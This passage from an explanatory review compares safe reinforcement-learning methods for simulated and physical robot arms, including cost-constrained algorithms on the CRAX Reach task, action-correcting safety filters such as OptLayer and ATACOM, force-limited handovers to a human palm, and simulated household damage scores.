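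The check doesn't cover the other inherited tasks, because Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made some of them harder. The Goal task in CRAX has more goals and denser hazards, so its scores aren't comparable with published scores for the Safety-Gymnasium task of the same name. The simulator behind CRAX also lacks some of the original MuJoCo's collision types. This hardly affects flat hazards that an arm passes through, but it could limit tasks in which an arm touches solid objects.

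### Is there a standard safe Reacher?

Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used suite, but the evidence is thin because they give no count of papers and no citation. The claim is plausible, since they chose to reuse its tasks and compare their speed against it. Even if the claim is right, it applies to safe control in general, where most tasks involve navigation or walking.

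Reaching arms have no standard benchmark suite. The tasks that Sootla, Feng, Dai and Tomilin each built with colleagues differ in what they forbid, which parts of the arm the safety rule covers and how large the cost budget is, and no formula converts one task's costs into another's.

The explanation is partly timing, since Sootla's and Feng's groups published their tasks in 2022, before any of the table's suites with an arm came out. But Dai and colleagues published theirs in 2024, and two of them, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang, had helped build Safety-Gymnasium, the leading suite. It has no Reacher, so the group wrote its own.

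Researchers sometimes have good reason to build their own task. An algorithm for torque limits needs a task with torque limits, and can't be tested with contact costs. A custom task also lets researchers isolate one difficulty, as Feng and colleagues did by placing goals inside unsafe regions. But the same people then choose the algorithm, the hazard and the budget, and they can unintentionally adjust all three until the method looks good. Running the method on an existing arm task as well would guard against this, and Reach is fast enough that the extra test would take little time.

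The format has become standard. Researchers separate cost from reward, train under a cost budget, often set at 25, and compare against a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty. This makes papers easier to read, but it can make their results look more comparable than they are. Before comparing two scores for a "safe Reacher", a reader has to check that the scores come from the same task and baseline code.

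## How well do learning methods keep a simulated arm out of hazards?

On Reach, the arm task in CRAX, most safe learning methods bring the average cost per episode below the budget of 25, but none keeps the arm out of the hazards entirely. The methods differ much more in reward. With ten hazards in the workspace, two methods that stay within budget earn 61% and 9% of the reward of an unconstrained arm. The difference comes partly from how each method handles the cost during training and partly from settings unrelated to safety.

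### Adjusting the penalty weight

The Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as an ordinary penalty does, but it changes the weight λ as training goes on. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average cost J with the budget d and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J − d))

The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls, but never below zero, while the policy is under budget.

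In the earlier example of an arm with a direct path (cost 40) and a detour (cost 10), the detour becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds 2/3. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, each update on the direct path adds 0.15, so the weight passes 2/3 at the fifth update. But a neural network needs many updates to learn the detour, and the weight keeps rising while it learns. If learning takes another 20 updates, the weight reaches 3.75 and then takes 21 updates on the detour to fall back below 2/3. A delay twice as long would push the weight past 6, where the best policy is to stay still.

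Dai and colleagues say this delay made Lagrangian methods oscillate around the limit in their experiments. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the other half of the cycle, in which the weight falls once the policy is safe, the reward dominates again and the policy drifts back over the limit.

The PID variant borrows a formula from industrial controllers such as thermostats. (The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative.) If e is the current excess, J − d, the weight is

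λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe)

where Σe is the excess added up over past updates and Δe is its latest change. The ordinary Lagrangian update is roughly the middle term alone. The first term responds immediately and disappears as soon as the arm is back within budget, and the third raises the weight when the cost is climbing.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues set K_P to 10 and the other two gains to 0.01. The proportional term is zero when the cost equals the budget, so it can't keep the weight up at that point, and a controller that relies on it may settle slightly over budget. Results on two of the three tasks they tested fit this explanation. When they cut K_P from 10 to 1, the cost rose from 24.2 to 25.4 on Reach and from 25.1 to 28.3 on Point Goal, where a rolling sphere drives to goals among hazards. On Point Push, where the sphere has to push a block, the cost fell.

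PID isn't a reliable improvement on other robots either. Liu and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with its PID version on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none with an arm, using soft actor-critic and a cost limit of 25. PID reduced the average cost from 195.3 to 3.0 on HalfCheetah but increased it from 17.1 to 34.1 on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

Their own method adds a second weight. During training, the program tries small random changes to each action the policy proposes. When a change lowers the predicted cost by enough, the program adjusts the policy towards the changed action. The second weight sets the strength of this adjustment and never falls, so the adjustment is still at full strength the next time the policy exceeds the limit. Average costs stayed within the limit on all eight tasks.

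P3O, another method in CRAX, also adjusts a penalty weight, but by multiplication. The weight starts at 0.01, rises by 10% when the policy breaks the constraint, and otherwise falls by 10%. It reaches 1 only after 49 increases in a row, so the penalty is weak early in training.

### Sauté RL, CRPO and FOCOPS

Sauté RL, which shows the policy its remaining budget z and penalises it for overspending, updates z at every step:

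z ← (z − c) / γ

where c is the cost of the step and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, z is simply what is left of the budget. With γ = 0.99, whatever is left grows by about 1% per step, so a late contact uses up less of the original budget than an early one. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their experiments with the method, while Tomilin and colleagues set it to 0.99. The difference has large effects, which the comparison between tasks below brings out.

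Because the policy observes the budget, a designer can change the budget after training by starting z at another value. Sootla and colleagues tried this on a double pendulum. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

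Before each update, CRPO compares the estimated cost with the limit. The update works only on raising the reward if the policy is within the limit, and only on reducing the cost if it is over. CRPO uses no penalty weight, so there is no delay while one builds up. But it keeps raising the reward until the policy crosses the limit, so the cost tends to finish just above or below it. On Point Goal, its average cost was 24.8, 26.1 and 25.9 at the three difficulty levels.

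FOCOPS first works out what the ideal next policy would be, then trains the network towards it. For an action a in a given state, the ideal probability is

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · exp((A_r − ν A_c) / τ)

A_r is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action in that state, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. The weight ν rises and falls with the excess cost, much as λ does. The constant τ keeps the new policy close to the old one, and Tomilin and colleagues set it to 1.5.

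An action might have A_r = 1 and A_c = 2 because it swings the elbow through a hazard to reach the target sooner. The formula multiplies that action's probability by 1.7 when ν is 0.1 and by 0.51 when ν is 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. FOCOPS also leaves a state out of the update once the network's action probabilities there have moved too far from the old ones.

### Scores on Reach

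Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. Level 1 has 4 hazards, Level 2 has 7 and Level 3 has 10. PPO ignores the cost, so its results show roughly how much reward the arm can get when safety doesn't matter.

| Method | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 205.9 | 84.8 | 203.6 | 74.1 | 206.2 | 105.6 |
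| PPO with a fixed penalty | 82.6 | 19.8 | 144.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2 | 23.9 | 66.6 | 24.9 | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| PPO-PID | 89.4 | 23.4 | 129.9 | 26.1 | 42.7 | 23.6 |
| PPOSauté | 176.6 | 6.2 | 104.2 | 13.1 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| P3O | 98.6 | 24.6 | 139.3 | 24.7 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 | 24.6 | 177.5 | 24.6 | 125.4 | 24.2 |
| CRPO | 109.9 | 21.3 | 186.9 | 23.0 | 140.0 | 25.0 |

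PPOSauté, the version of Sauté RL built on PPO, has the best result at Level 1, with 86% of PPO's reward and 7% of its cost. PPO-Lagrangian, the usual baseline, earns less than half of PPO's reward. The Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic also meets the cost budget at Level 1, but earns only slightly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian.

At Level 3, CRPO has the highest reward of the safe learning methods, but its cost is printed as 25.0, and a policy counts as safe only if its cost is below 25. Tomilin and colleagues list CRPO as safe on 38% of the Level 3 tasks, or three of eight, and its costs on three other tasks are well below the limit, so they seem to have counted it as unsafe on this one. That makes FOCOPS the winner, with 15 points less reward and 0.8 less cost than CRPO. If each step of contact with one hazard adds 1 to the cost, the two methods differ by less than one step of contact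 per episode.

PPO-Lagrangian stays well within the cost budget at Level 3, but its reward of 18.5 suggests that the arm seldom gets near the target. This problem isn't visible from the cost results alone.

Levels with more hazards are not always harder. Five of the seven safe methods earned more reward with 7 hazards than with 4, and PPO had a lower cost with 7. The placement of the hazards evidently matters more than their number.

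Most of the costs are just below the limit of 25, because these methods keep cost under the limit but do not minimize it. Each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, so FOCOPS leaves the arm in a hazard for about an eighth of each episode at every level. PPOSauté has much lower costs because its limit applies to each episode separately, so its average has to be well below the limit for high-cost episodes to stay under it.

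### Starting with fewer hazards

Since training directly at Level 3 often gave poor policies, Tomilin and colleagues tried two other approaches. One was curriculum training, in which the arm trains at Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the data at each. This improved performance on Reach for every method they tried except PPO-PID, even though the arm trained far less at Level 3.

In the other approach, they trained an unconstrained PPO policy at Level 3 for half of the training steps, then continued training it with a safe method for the other half. On Reach, every method except FOCOPS ended up over budget. They suggest that unconstrained policies struggle to adapt to safety constraints on this task.

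The arm's two postures may explain this. An arm trained without constraints may learn to keep its fingertip on the target with its elbow in a hazard. To move the elbow to the safe side, it has to straighten or fold, which takes the fingertip off the target and temporarily lowers the reward. That change would be hard to find through small policy updates. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results on Walker Pathway, where transfer from an unconstrained policy helped. In that task, a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, and it can improve by shifting its steps a little at a time.

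### Seeds and settings

Scores vary a lot between training runs, which the averages don't show. On Reach, as on Point Push, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty. With ten seeds, the 95% interval ranges from about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. At Level 1 of Reach, PPO-PID, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO all score between 89 and 110, so an interval of 15% either way would make all four overlap.

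Ordinary training settings can matter even more than seeds. The entropy coefficient is a small bonus for keeping actions varied, so that the policy continues to explore. Tomilin and colleagues varied it on Level 1 of Reach, in runs of 300 million steps with three seeds each:

| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 32.0 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
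| 0.005 (default) | 38.0 | 25.6 | 112.9 | 24.3 |
| 0.02 | 117.3 | 24.3 | 111.5 | 24.3 |

FOCOPS earns three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian at the default setting, but PPO-Lagrangian is slightly ahead when the setting is 0.02. PPO also limits how much an update can change the probability of an action, and lowering that limit from 0.3 to 0.1 had almost the same effect, raising PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38.0 to 108.7.

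Each of these figures comes from only three seeds, which can be misleading on this task. But PPO-PID shows the same pattern: its figure rises from 11.0 with no entropy bonus to 110.5 with a bonus of 0.02, so the effect is probably real.

The settings that control safety had less influence. Except in PPOSauté, none changed a method's reward by more than a factor of about 2.5. For example, raising PPO-Lagrangian's step size for λ from 3 to 30 lowered its reward from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised its cost from 24.0 to 28.3.

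The main results use default settings from Brax, a physics simulator whose developers tuned them for unconstrained walking and running. FOCOPS happens to do well with these settings, while the PPO-based methods don't. Its lead over PPO-Lagrangian on Reach may therefore come more from exploration and the size of policy updates than from how either method handles cost. FOCOPS still has a practical advantage, since an engineer with no time for tuning would get a decent policy from it.

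### Two scores for PPOSauté

PPOSauté's winning score at Level 1 is hard to reconcile with another result from the same experiments. In the main table, its reward is 176.6 and its cost is 6.2 over ten seeds. In a separate test of safety settings, its reward is 24.8 and its cost is 12.1 over three seeds, though both results appear to use the same discount factor (0.99), penalty (−1) and number of steps (500 million). Tomilin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

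Three unlucky seeds could produce a low score, but all five methods in the settings test did worse on Reach than in the main table:

| Method | Reward in the main table (ten seeds) | Reward in the settings test (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| PPOSauté | 176.6 | 24.8 |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 | 120.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2 | 56.8 |
| P3O | 98.6 | 31.4 |
| PPO-PID | 89.4 | 67.9 |

On Point Goal, the two sets of scores agree to within 1 point for all five methods, so the cause of the mismatch seems specific to Reach. The task may have changed between the two experiments, or the three seeds may have given every method the same awkward hazard layouts.

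How the researchers counted PPOSauté's reward may also have contributed. Its reward of −135.3 with a penalty of −20 must include the safety penalty, because the reward formula for Reach has no negative term as long as the fingertip stays within d_max of the target. If the main table leaves the penalty out, the two scores measure different things. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other four methods also did worse and their scores include no such penalty.

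Both results are within the cost budget, which is fairly good evidence that PPOSauté limits contact on Level 1. The evidence that it also reaches the target well is much weaker, so it is better to quote 176.6 and 24.8 together.

### Why the winner on Reach fails elsewhere

Success on Reach is a poor guide to the rest of the suite. At Level 1, with a cost budget of 25, PPOSauté had an average cost of 94.0 on Point Goal and 480.5 on Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid has to stay under a speed limit. It was safe on only a quarter of the suite's 24 combinations of task and level.

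Tomilin and colleagues report that the discount factor determines whether PPOSauté has any effect on the cost. Some rough arithmetic shows how. If the cost is spread evenly over an episode of T steps, its discounted total is

(cost per step) × (1 − 0.99^T) / 0.01

For long episodes, this is about 100 times the cost per step, whatever their exact length. The table applies the formula to unconstrained PPO at Level 1. Spider Lift is a walking task in which certain feet must stay off the ground, and in Point Circle the sphere must circle a point without leaving the arena.

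| Task | Steps | PPO's cost | PPO's cost after discounting | PPOSauté's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 45.0 | 4.5 | 46.0 |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 100.4 | 10 | 94.0 |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 227.7 | 11 | 244.3 |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 59.5 | 12 | 49.8 |
| Reach | 200 | 84.8 | 37 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 1,153.0 | 58 | 480.5 |

Assuming that z starts at 25, PPO already meets the discounted budget on the first four tasks, so PPOSauté's constraint should not change its behavior, and its cost is close to PPO's. On Reach and Humanoid Velocity, PPO exceeds the discounted budget, and PPOSauté cuts the cost sharply. Its cost of 480.5 on Humanoid Velocity is 0.24 per step, or about 24 after discounting, just inside the limit. PPOSauté apparently met the discounted limit in its formula, but the reported score is the undiscounted total.

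Changing the discount factor doesn't fix the method. At 0.999, which gives late contacts much more weight than 0.99 does, the cost fell to 0.2 on Point Goal and 4.0 on Point Push. But the reward also fell, to −0.6 and −5.1, so the robot was safe but failed at the tasks.

Other rankings change between tasks too. FOCOPS is the steadiest method on Reach, but it scored far lower than PPO-Lagrangian at Level 1 of Spider Lift (0.4 to 15.5) and on Humanoid Velocity (228 to 2,443). P3O had the best safe result in 8 of the 24 combinations, more than any other method, but in none of the three Reach combinations. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 23 of the 24 but had the best reward in only two.

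### Contact during training

All these scores describe the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the budget during training at Level 1 for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS. They averaged the excess over training, counting periods within budget as zero, and divided it by the budget. The budget was 25, so a value of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5.

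During training, P3O exceeded the budget by the most on every task except Point Circle, including Reach, as expected given how small its penalty starts. PPO-PID exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over. The PID formula is meant to reduce this excess, but the final scores don't show the difference. On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself.

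On Reach, FOCOPS also achieved a good reward earlier in training than the other three. Faster learning could reduce an arm's total contact by requiring fewer training episodes, even if the contact per episode stayed the same.

The arm can still touch hazards a great deal when this measure is zero. Training on Reach takes 2.5 million episodes. If the average cost per episode were exactly 25 throughout, with a cost of 1 per step of contact, the measure would be zero, but the arm would have spent 62.5 million steps in hazards, or about 14 days of simulated time.

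The measurements don't cover PPOSauté or CRPO. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL doesn't currently address violations during training, but suggest combining it with methods that do. Its penalty applies only after an episode has used up the budget, so the arm has to exceed the budget many times to learn what to avoid.

### Results on other versions of Reacher

Sauté RL also did well on the version of Reacher that Sootla and colleagues built themselves, with a budget of 10 per episode. They used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that also limits each policy update, and reported percentiles of the cost as well as the average:

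| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | −60.85 | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| PID-Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
| Lagrangian on the worst episodes | −60.91 | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 |
| Sauté | −61.35 | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |

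Every constrained method is within budget on average, but only Sauté RL is within budget at the 99th percentile. The other four went over budget in at least one episode in ten. CRAX reports only averages, so a method that passes on Reach could also go over budget in a similar share of episodes.

The fifth row shows the Lagrangian method applied to conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. This should improve the 99th percentile, but the result was worse than with the ordinary Lagrangian method. Sootla and colleagues say this approach fails on Reacher.

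The comparison may make Sauté RL look somewhat better than it is. The figures come from data collected during training, and none of the Lagrangian methods had converged on this task. Safety and reward also conflict little on this task. On Level 3 of Reach, where they conflict much more, PPOSauté kept its cost down to 11.6 but earned only a tenth of PPO's reward.

In the 2024 experiments on a position-constrained Reacher, Dai and colleagues tried to prevent violations by predicting them. Their method, CGPO, requires a simulator that can calculate how the total reward and total cost would change with each number in the policy network. Before each update, the program uses these slopes to estimate the cost of every policy within a small permitted step:

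- If all of them would be over the limit, it takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.
- If all of them would be within the limit, it takes the step that raises the reward fastest.
- Otherwise, it takes the step that raises the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.

CRPO also switches between cost and reward, but it reacts to the current policy's cost, whereas CGPO predicts the next policy's cost. Near the limit, 14% of CGPO's updates broke the constraint, compared with 31% for CPO and 46% to 68% for the other five methods. CGPO also reached its best permitted policy with the least experience, 1.15 million steps. CPO was next, with 1.98 million.

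The high percentages may reflect only small violations, because a method whose cost settles at the limit and fluctuates evenly around it will exceed the limit in half of its updates. CGPO's 14% is still a clear improvement. But the constraint on this task, as printed, doesn't keep the fingertip away from anything in particular, so the result is evidence that CGPO can stay within a numerical limit, not that it can keep an arm out of a hazard.

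## Do the results hold for physical arms and harder manipulation?

In the simulated Reach task, no safe learning method kept the arm entirely out of the hazards, and an average of 25 steps of contact would be unacceptable if the hazard were a person. Researchers who put learned policies on physical arms therefore often add a safety filter, which changes any proposed action that would break a constraint. With a filter and accurate information about where everything is, physical arms have completed reaching tasks without a collision, though the tests are small. But policies often break safety rules in a large benchmark of household tasks, such as clearing tableware, where no filter intervenes.

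### Correcting an action before the arm moves

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) starts with a two-link arm like the one in Reacher. Each link is 0.1 m long, and a target and a round obstacle are placed at random in each episode. Unlike the policy in Reach, this one observes the obstacle's position. The paper first tries penalties for collisions. The arm receives a reward of 2 for each step within 3 cm of the target and a penalty of between 20 and 1,000 for a collision, which also ends the episode.

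With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because the reward for ten steps at the target offsets a collision. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the target. The reward for a full 200-step episode at the target is 400, too little to offset a collision. Penalties of 100 and 200 worked better, and the arm collided half as often with 200 as with 100. But the arm still had to collide many times to learn from any of these penalties, so none of them can be used for training on hardware.

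OptLayer replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest action that satisfies every constraint:

minimise ½ ‖x − a‖² subject to G x ≤ h

Here a is the proposed change in the joint angles, x is the change the arm makes, and each row of G and h expresses one limit. The limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. The filter added about 4 milliseconds per step.

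Joint limits are easy to write this way. If a joint is at 85° and must not pass 90°, x can't exceed 5°. Obstacles need a limit on the speed of approach. When the distance d between arm and obstacle falls below an outer threshold d_M, the filter requires

rate of change of d ≥ −ξ (d − d_m) / (d_M − d_m)

where d_m is the inner safety threshold and ξ is the highest approach speed. Suppose the two thresholds are 10 cm and 2 cm, and ξ is 0.5 m/s. At 6 cm the arm may approach at no more than 0.25 m/s. At 2 cm it may not approach at all, and at 1 cm it has to back away.

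The correction can change the direction of a motion as well as its speed. Suppose the two-link arm lies straight along the x-axis with an obstacle just above its fingertip. The fingertip rises at 0.2 w₁ + 0.1 w₂ metres per second, where w₁ and w₂ are the speeds of the base and elbow joints in radians per second. If the limit is 0.1 m/s and the policy outputs speeds of 1 and 0, the fingertip would rise at twice the limit without the correction. The nearest allowed pair is 0.6 and −0.2, so the base slows down and the elbow starts to bend away from the obstacle.

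The filter needs the shape of every link, the joint limits, the arm's masses (for torque limits) and the position of every obstacle. Manufacturers publish much of this information in standard files, which let Pham and colleagues generate the joint constraints automatically. They had to build the collision shapes by hand. For a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, they enforced 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

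Constraints can also conflict. If an obstacle approaches faster than the joint speed limits let the arm retreat, no action satisfies both the speed limits and the collision constraint, so the filter has no valid action to return.

### Training with the filter on

In simulation, Pham and colleagues trained the UR5 for 7,000 episodes to reach a target near a floating obstacle. Without the filter, the arm learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions. With the filter, it never collided, even during training. How fast it learned depended on which actions they fed to the learning algorithm:

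| Actions the arm executed | Actions used for learning | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | Never reached it | n/a |
| Corrected | Both, with a penalty for proposals that broke a constraint | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

Kasaura and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with torque limits on Reacher.

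Pham and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical UR5, using a camera and printed markers to locate the target and the obstacle. The policy trained without the filter reached the target but knocked over a balloon on the way. The best policy trained with the filter went around the balloon. It also followed a target on a toy train, and the arm backed away when the obstacle came close. But the filter was on only for the second policy, so the comparison can't show whether that policy would have avoided the balloon without it.

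Finally, Pham and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on the physical arm, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. The arm never touched the cake in six hours. After each episode it replayed its path in reverse, because a direct move back to the start could have hit something. At the original speed, these resets take up half of the training time and produce no new experience. At 10 seconds per episode, the 3,250 episodes from the simulated task would take 9 hours on the physical arm, or 18 with resets. The physical task was simplified, and they concede that learning from scratch may remain too slow even for simple tasks.

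Reversing the path is also a way to reset that is particularly well suited to reaching. It returns the arm to its starting position, but it doesn't undo changes to objects, such as a knocked-over cup or spilled water.

### Building the limits into the controls

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes what the policy's outputs mean so that, in principle, every output is a permitted motion. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a post by some of the method's developers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point that moves only along the sphere's surface never leaves it. If that surface represents the constraint, a policy limited to those directions can't break the constraint.

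A limit such as "keep this joint below 90°" describes a whole range of angles, not a surface, so the method adds an extra variable μ. The limit θ − 90 ≤ 0 becomes

θ − 90 + ½ μ² = 0

μ is 2 at 88°, 1 at 89.5° and 0 at the 90° limit. Differentiating the equation gives the joint's speed as −μ times the rate of change of μ. For a given rate of change in μ, the joint therefore turns half as fast at 89.5° as at 88°, and stops at 90°.

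This works perfectly only in continuous time. A digital controller moves the robot in steps, and a straight step along a tangent ends slightly off a curved surface. On a circle with a radius of 10 cm, a 1 cm step ends 0.5 mm outside. Halving the step length cuts the drift per step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total drift is halved. The developers say that violations can be made arbitrarily small but not zero. They add a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface, and consider the remaining error minor because real sensors and motors are imprecise anyway. A designer can also set the limit a few centimetres from the obstacle, so that a small violation doesn't cause a collision.

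*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends ATACOM to wheeled robots and moving obstacles and tests it on TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms. The paper also replaces the ½ μ² term, because μ and −μ give the same joint angle but opposite directions of motion, which can make training fail.

Their version needs a formula for how the robot responds to commands, the speed of each moving obstacle, and a smooth function for the distance to each obstacle. There is no simple formula for the distance to a person, so they trained a neural network to estimate the distance from any point to a human body in any posture. In the simulated table and shelf tasks, the program checks the distance at nine points along the moving arm.

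The policies were trained in simulation and tested on the physical robot in two sets of 25 trials. In the first set, the arm reached for two objects on a bookcase. It had no collisions and succeeded 90% of the time for each object, though that figure must be rounded, since 90% of 25 isn't a whole number. In the second, the robot delivered a cup of granulated sugar, used in place of water, while a person who had been told to ignore the robot reached for something nearby. The robot spilled the sugar in one trial and never hit the person. The closest distance between them averaged 18.5 cm.

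Liu and colleagues describe these results as 100% safety, but zero collisions in 25 trials is statistically compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11%. In simulation, training on the cup task produced an average of 9.2 collisions over 2 million steps, with ATACOM active throughout. If that task ran at 30 steps per second like their other arm tasks, this is about one collision every two hours. That rate is low for a policy still learning, but a factory would be unlikely to accept it.

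The physical tests also relied on a motion capture system, which tracks objects and people with external cameras. Liu and colleagues state that safety requires perfect perception and a controller that follows commands accurately. They consider training from scratch on the physical robot impractical because it takes a long time, resets are difficult and random exploration strains the motors.

### Keeping a stop in reserve

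OptLayer and ATACOM both restrict the next step, but a series of permitted steps can still leave the robot trapped. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator but ends up surrounded by the group. An arm could be trapped the same way between a shelf behind it and a person approaching from the front.

A stricter filter permits an action only if the arm could still stop afterwards before reaching anywhere a person might be by then. An arm that can brake at 5 m/s² stops from 1 m/s in 0.2 seconds, travelling 10 cm. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, so the arm needs a gap of at least 50 cm at this speed. At 0.25 m/s, it stops in 0.05 seconds and needs a gap of only about 11 cm. The arm therefore has to slow down as people come closer.

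This filter depends on information about how hard the arm can brake, where people are and how fast they can move. If a hand can move at 4 m/s instead of 2, the 50 cm gap is too small. The filter also guarantees only that the arm will be at rest when a person reaches it, so the person can still bump into it.

### When the arm has to touch a person

In some tasks, contact is unavoidable. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a UR3e, a small six-joint arm, to pick objects such as screws from a person's open palm. Their safety requirement limits the force against the hand to 50 N, a figure they take from earlier research on contact forces.

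Their reward includes a bonus of 500 for contact and a safety term with a weight of 2. They print separate formulas for forces below and above the limit, but both simplify to 50 − F, where F is the force in newtons. Contact therefore earns

500 + 2 (50 − F)

plus smaller terms. Nothing special happens at 50 N, and contact earns a positive reward up to 300 N. Gentle contact simply earns more, so this is an ordinary penalty and not a limit. (As printed, the reward also increases with jerky motion, which the text calls a penalty. Presumably the program subtracts it.)

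The force term still had a large effect in simulation. An arm trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and the final version, which also had terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand, reached 0.2%. Mulkana and colleagues compared it with two standard methods:

| Method | Success | Episodes over 50 N | Violation rate |
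|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.3% | 7 | 2.41% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian penalty | 55.6% | 1 | 0.20% |

The abstract gives ContactRL's success rate as 87.7%. The violation rates are also puzzling, because one violation in the stated 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%. They imply about 500 episodes for ContactRL and 290 for CPO. In any case, ContactRL and the Lagrangian method had one violation each, so the results show no difference in safety between them. ContactRL does succeed more often and move more smoothly.

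For the physical arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that limits kinetic energy:

½ m v² ≤ 0.30 J

With their mass of 0.93 kg, this gives a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter scales the velocity down without changing its direction. The filter is much simpler than OptLayer and does not need the position of the hand.

The claim that the energy limit keeps the force below 50 N depends on how far the hand gives way. If the hand absorbs 0.30 J over 6 mm, the average force is 50 N, and over 3 mm it is 100 N. The motors can also keep pushing after the arm has stopped, when its kinetic energy is zero, so the limit doesn't protect a hand pinned against a table. The measured forces are therefore better evidence of safety than the formula.

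The measured forces were reassuringly low. Twelve people each took part in 30 handovers. The force stayed below 10 N, roughly the weight of a 1 kg object, in all 360 trials, and below 7 N in 95% of them. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces and the cube the lowest, but the statistical test behind this comparison has degrees of freedom that match eight participants, not twelve.

The handovers are weaker evidence that the arm can do the job alone, because some participants moved their hands to help it complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaches, the arm ended within 1 cm of the goal only half the time. The participants were also told to be cautious, which people in a busy workshop may not be.

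Force is an incomplete measure of harm too. A force of 10 N creates 100 times as much pressure on a square millimetre, such as the tip of a screw, as on a square centimetre. Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that comfort also depends on contact area, duration and impulse.

### Measuring damage

A force limit for a palm is no use for a wine glass, and a household robot handles both. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give the robot and every object in a simulated home a "health" score that starts at 100 and falls with damage. For mechanical damage, the loss at each step is

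Λ · max(α F∥ + β F⊥ − threshold, 0)

F∥ is the part of the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and F⊥ is the rest, as in a squeeze. The weights α and β determine how much each matters, and Λ determines how quickly damage builds up above the threshold. A fragile object has a low threshold and a high Λ.

Suppose a glass has a threshold of 20 N, Λ is 0.5 and both weights are 1. A single-step knock of 100 N takes off 40 points. Squeezing the glass at 25 N takes off 2.5 points per step and destroys it after 40 steps. Squeezing it at 20 N does no damage, no matter how long the squeeze lasts.

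This corrects a weakness of Reach, where a fast collision counts for less than a slow one. But the printed formula still depends on the simulator's time step. With twice as many steps per second, the same squeeze does twice the damage per second unless Λ is halved. Setting the numbers also requires a judgement about every material. Balaji and colleagues present the score as an approximation that ordinary robot simulators can compute, not as a prediction of when a particular glass will break.

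The paper's 32 household tasks include damage from heat, cold and liquids, which only one of its two simulators can model. Each task has a harmful shortcut and a safe solution. The paper reports that live damage feedback led people to give safer demonstrations when controlling the robot by hand, and that the score helped produce safer policies for a real robot.

### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

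Many recent manipulation policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200 simulated household tasks with a Franka arm. The tasks belong to six families, including Clutter, where the arm has to retrieve an object from crowded tableware without toppling anything, and Lid, where it has to cap a container before carrying it.

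Each task has safety rules written in temporal logic, which a program checks at every step. The program doesn't intervene when a rule is broken, so a policy can violate a rule and still complete the task. A policy can also satisfy every rule without completing the task, even by doing nothing, because the ordering rules use the "weak until" operator. For example, a rule against lifting a container before it is capped is satisfied if the arm never lifts the container.

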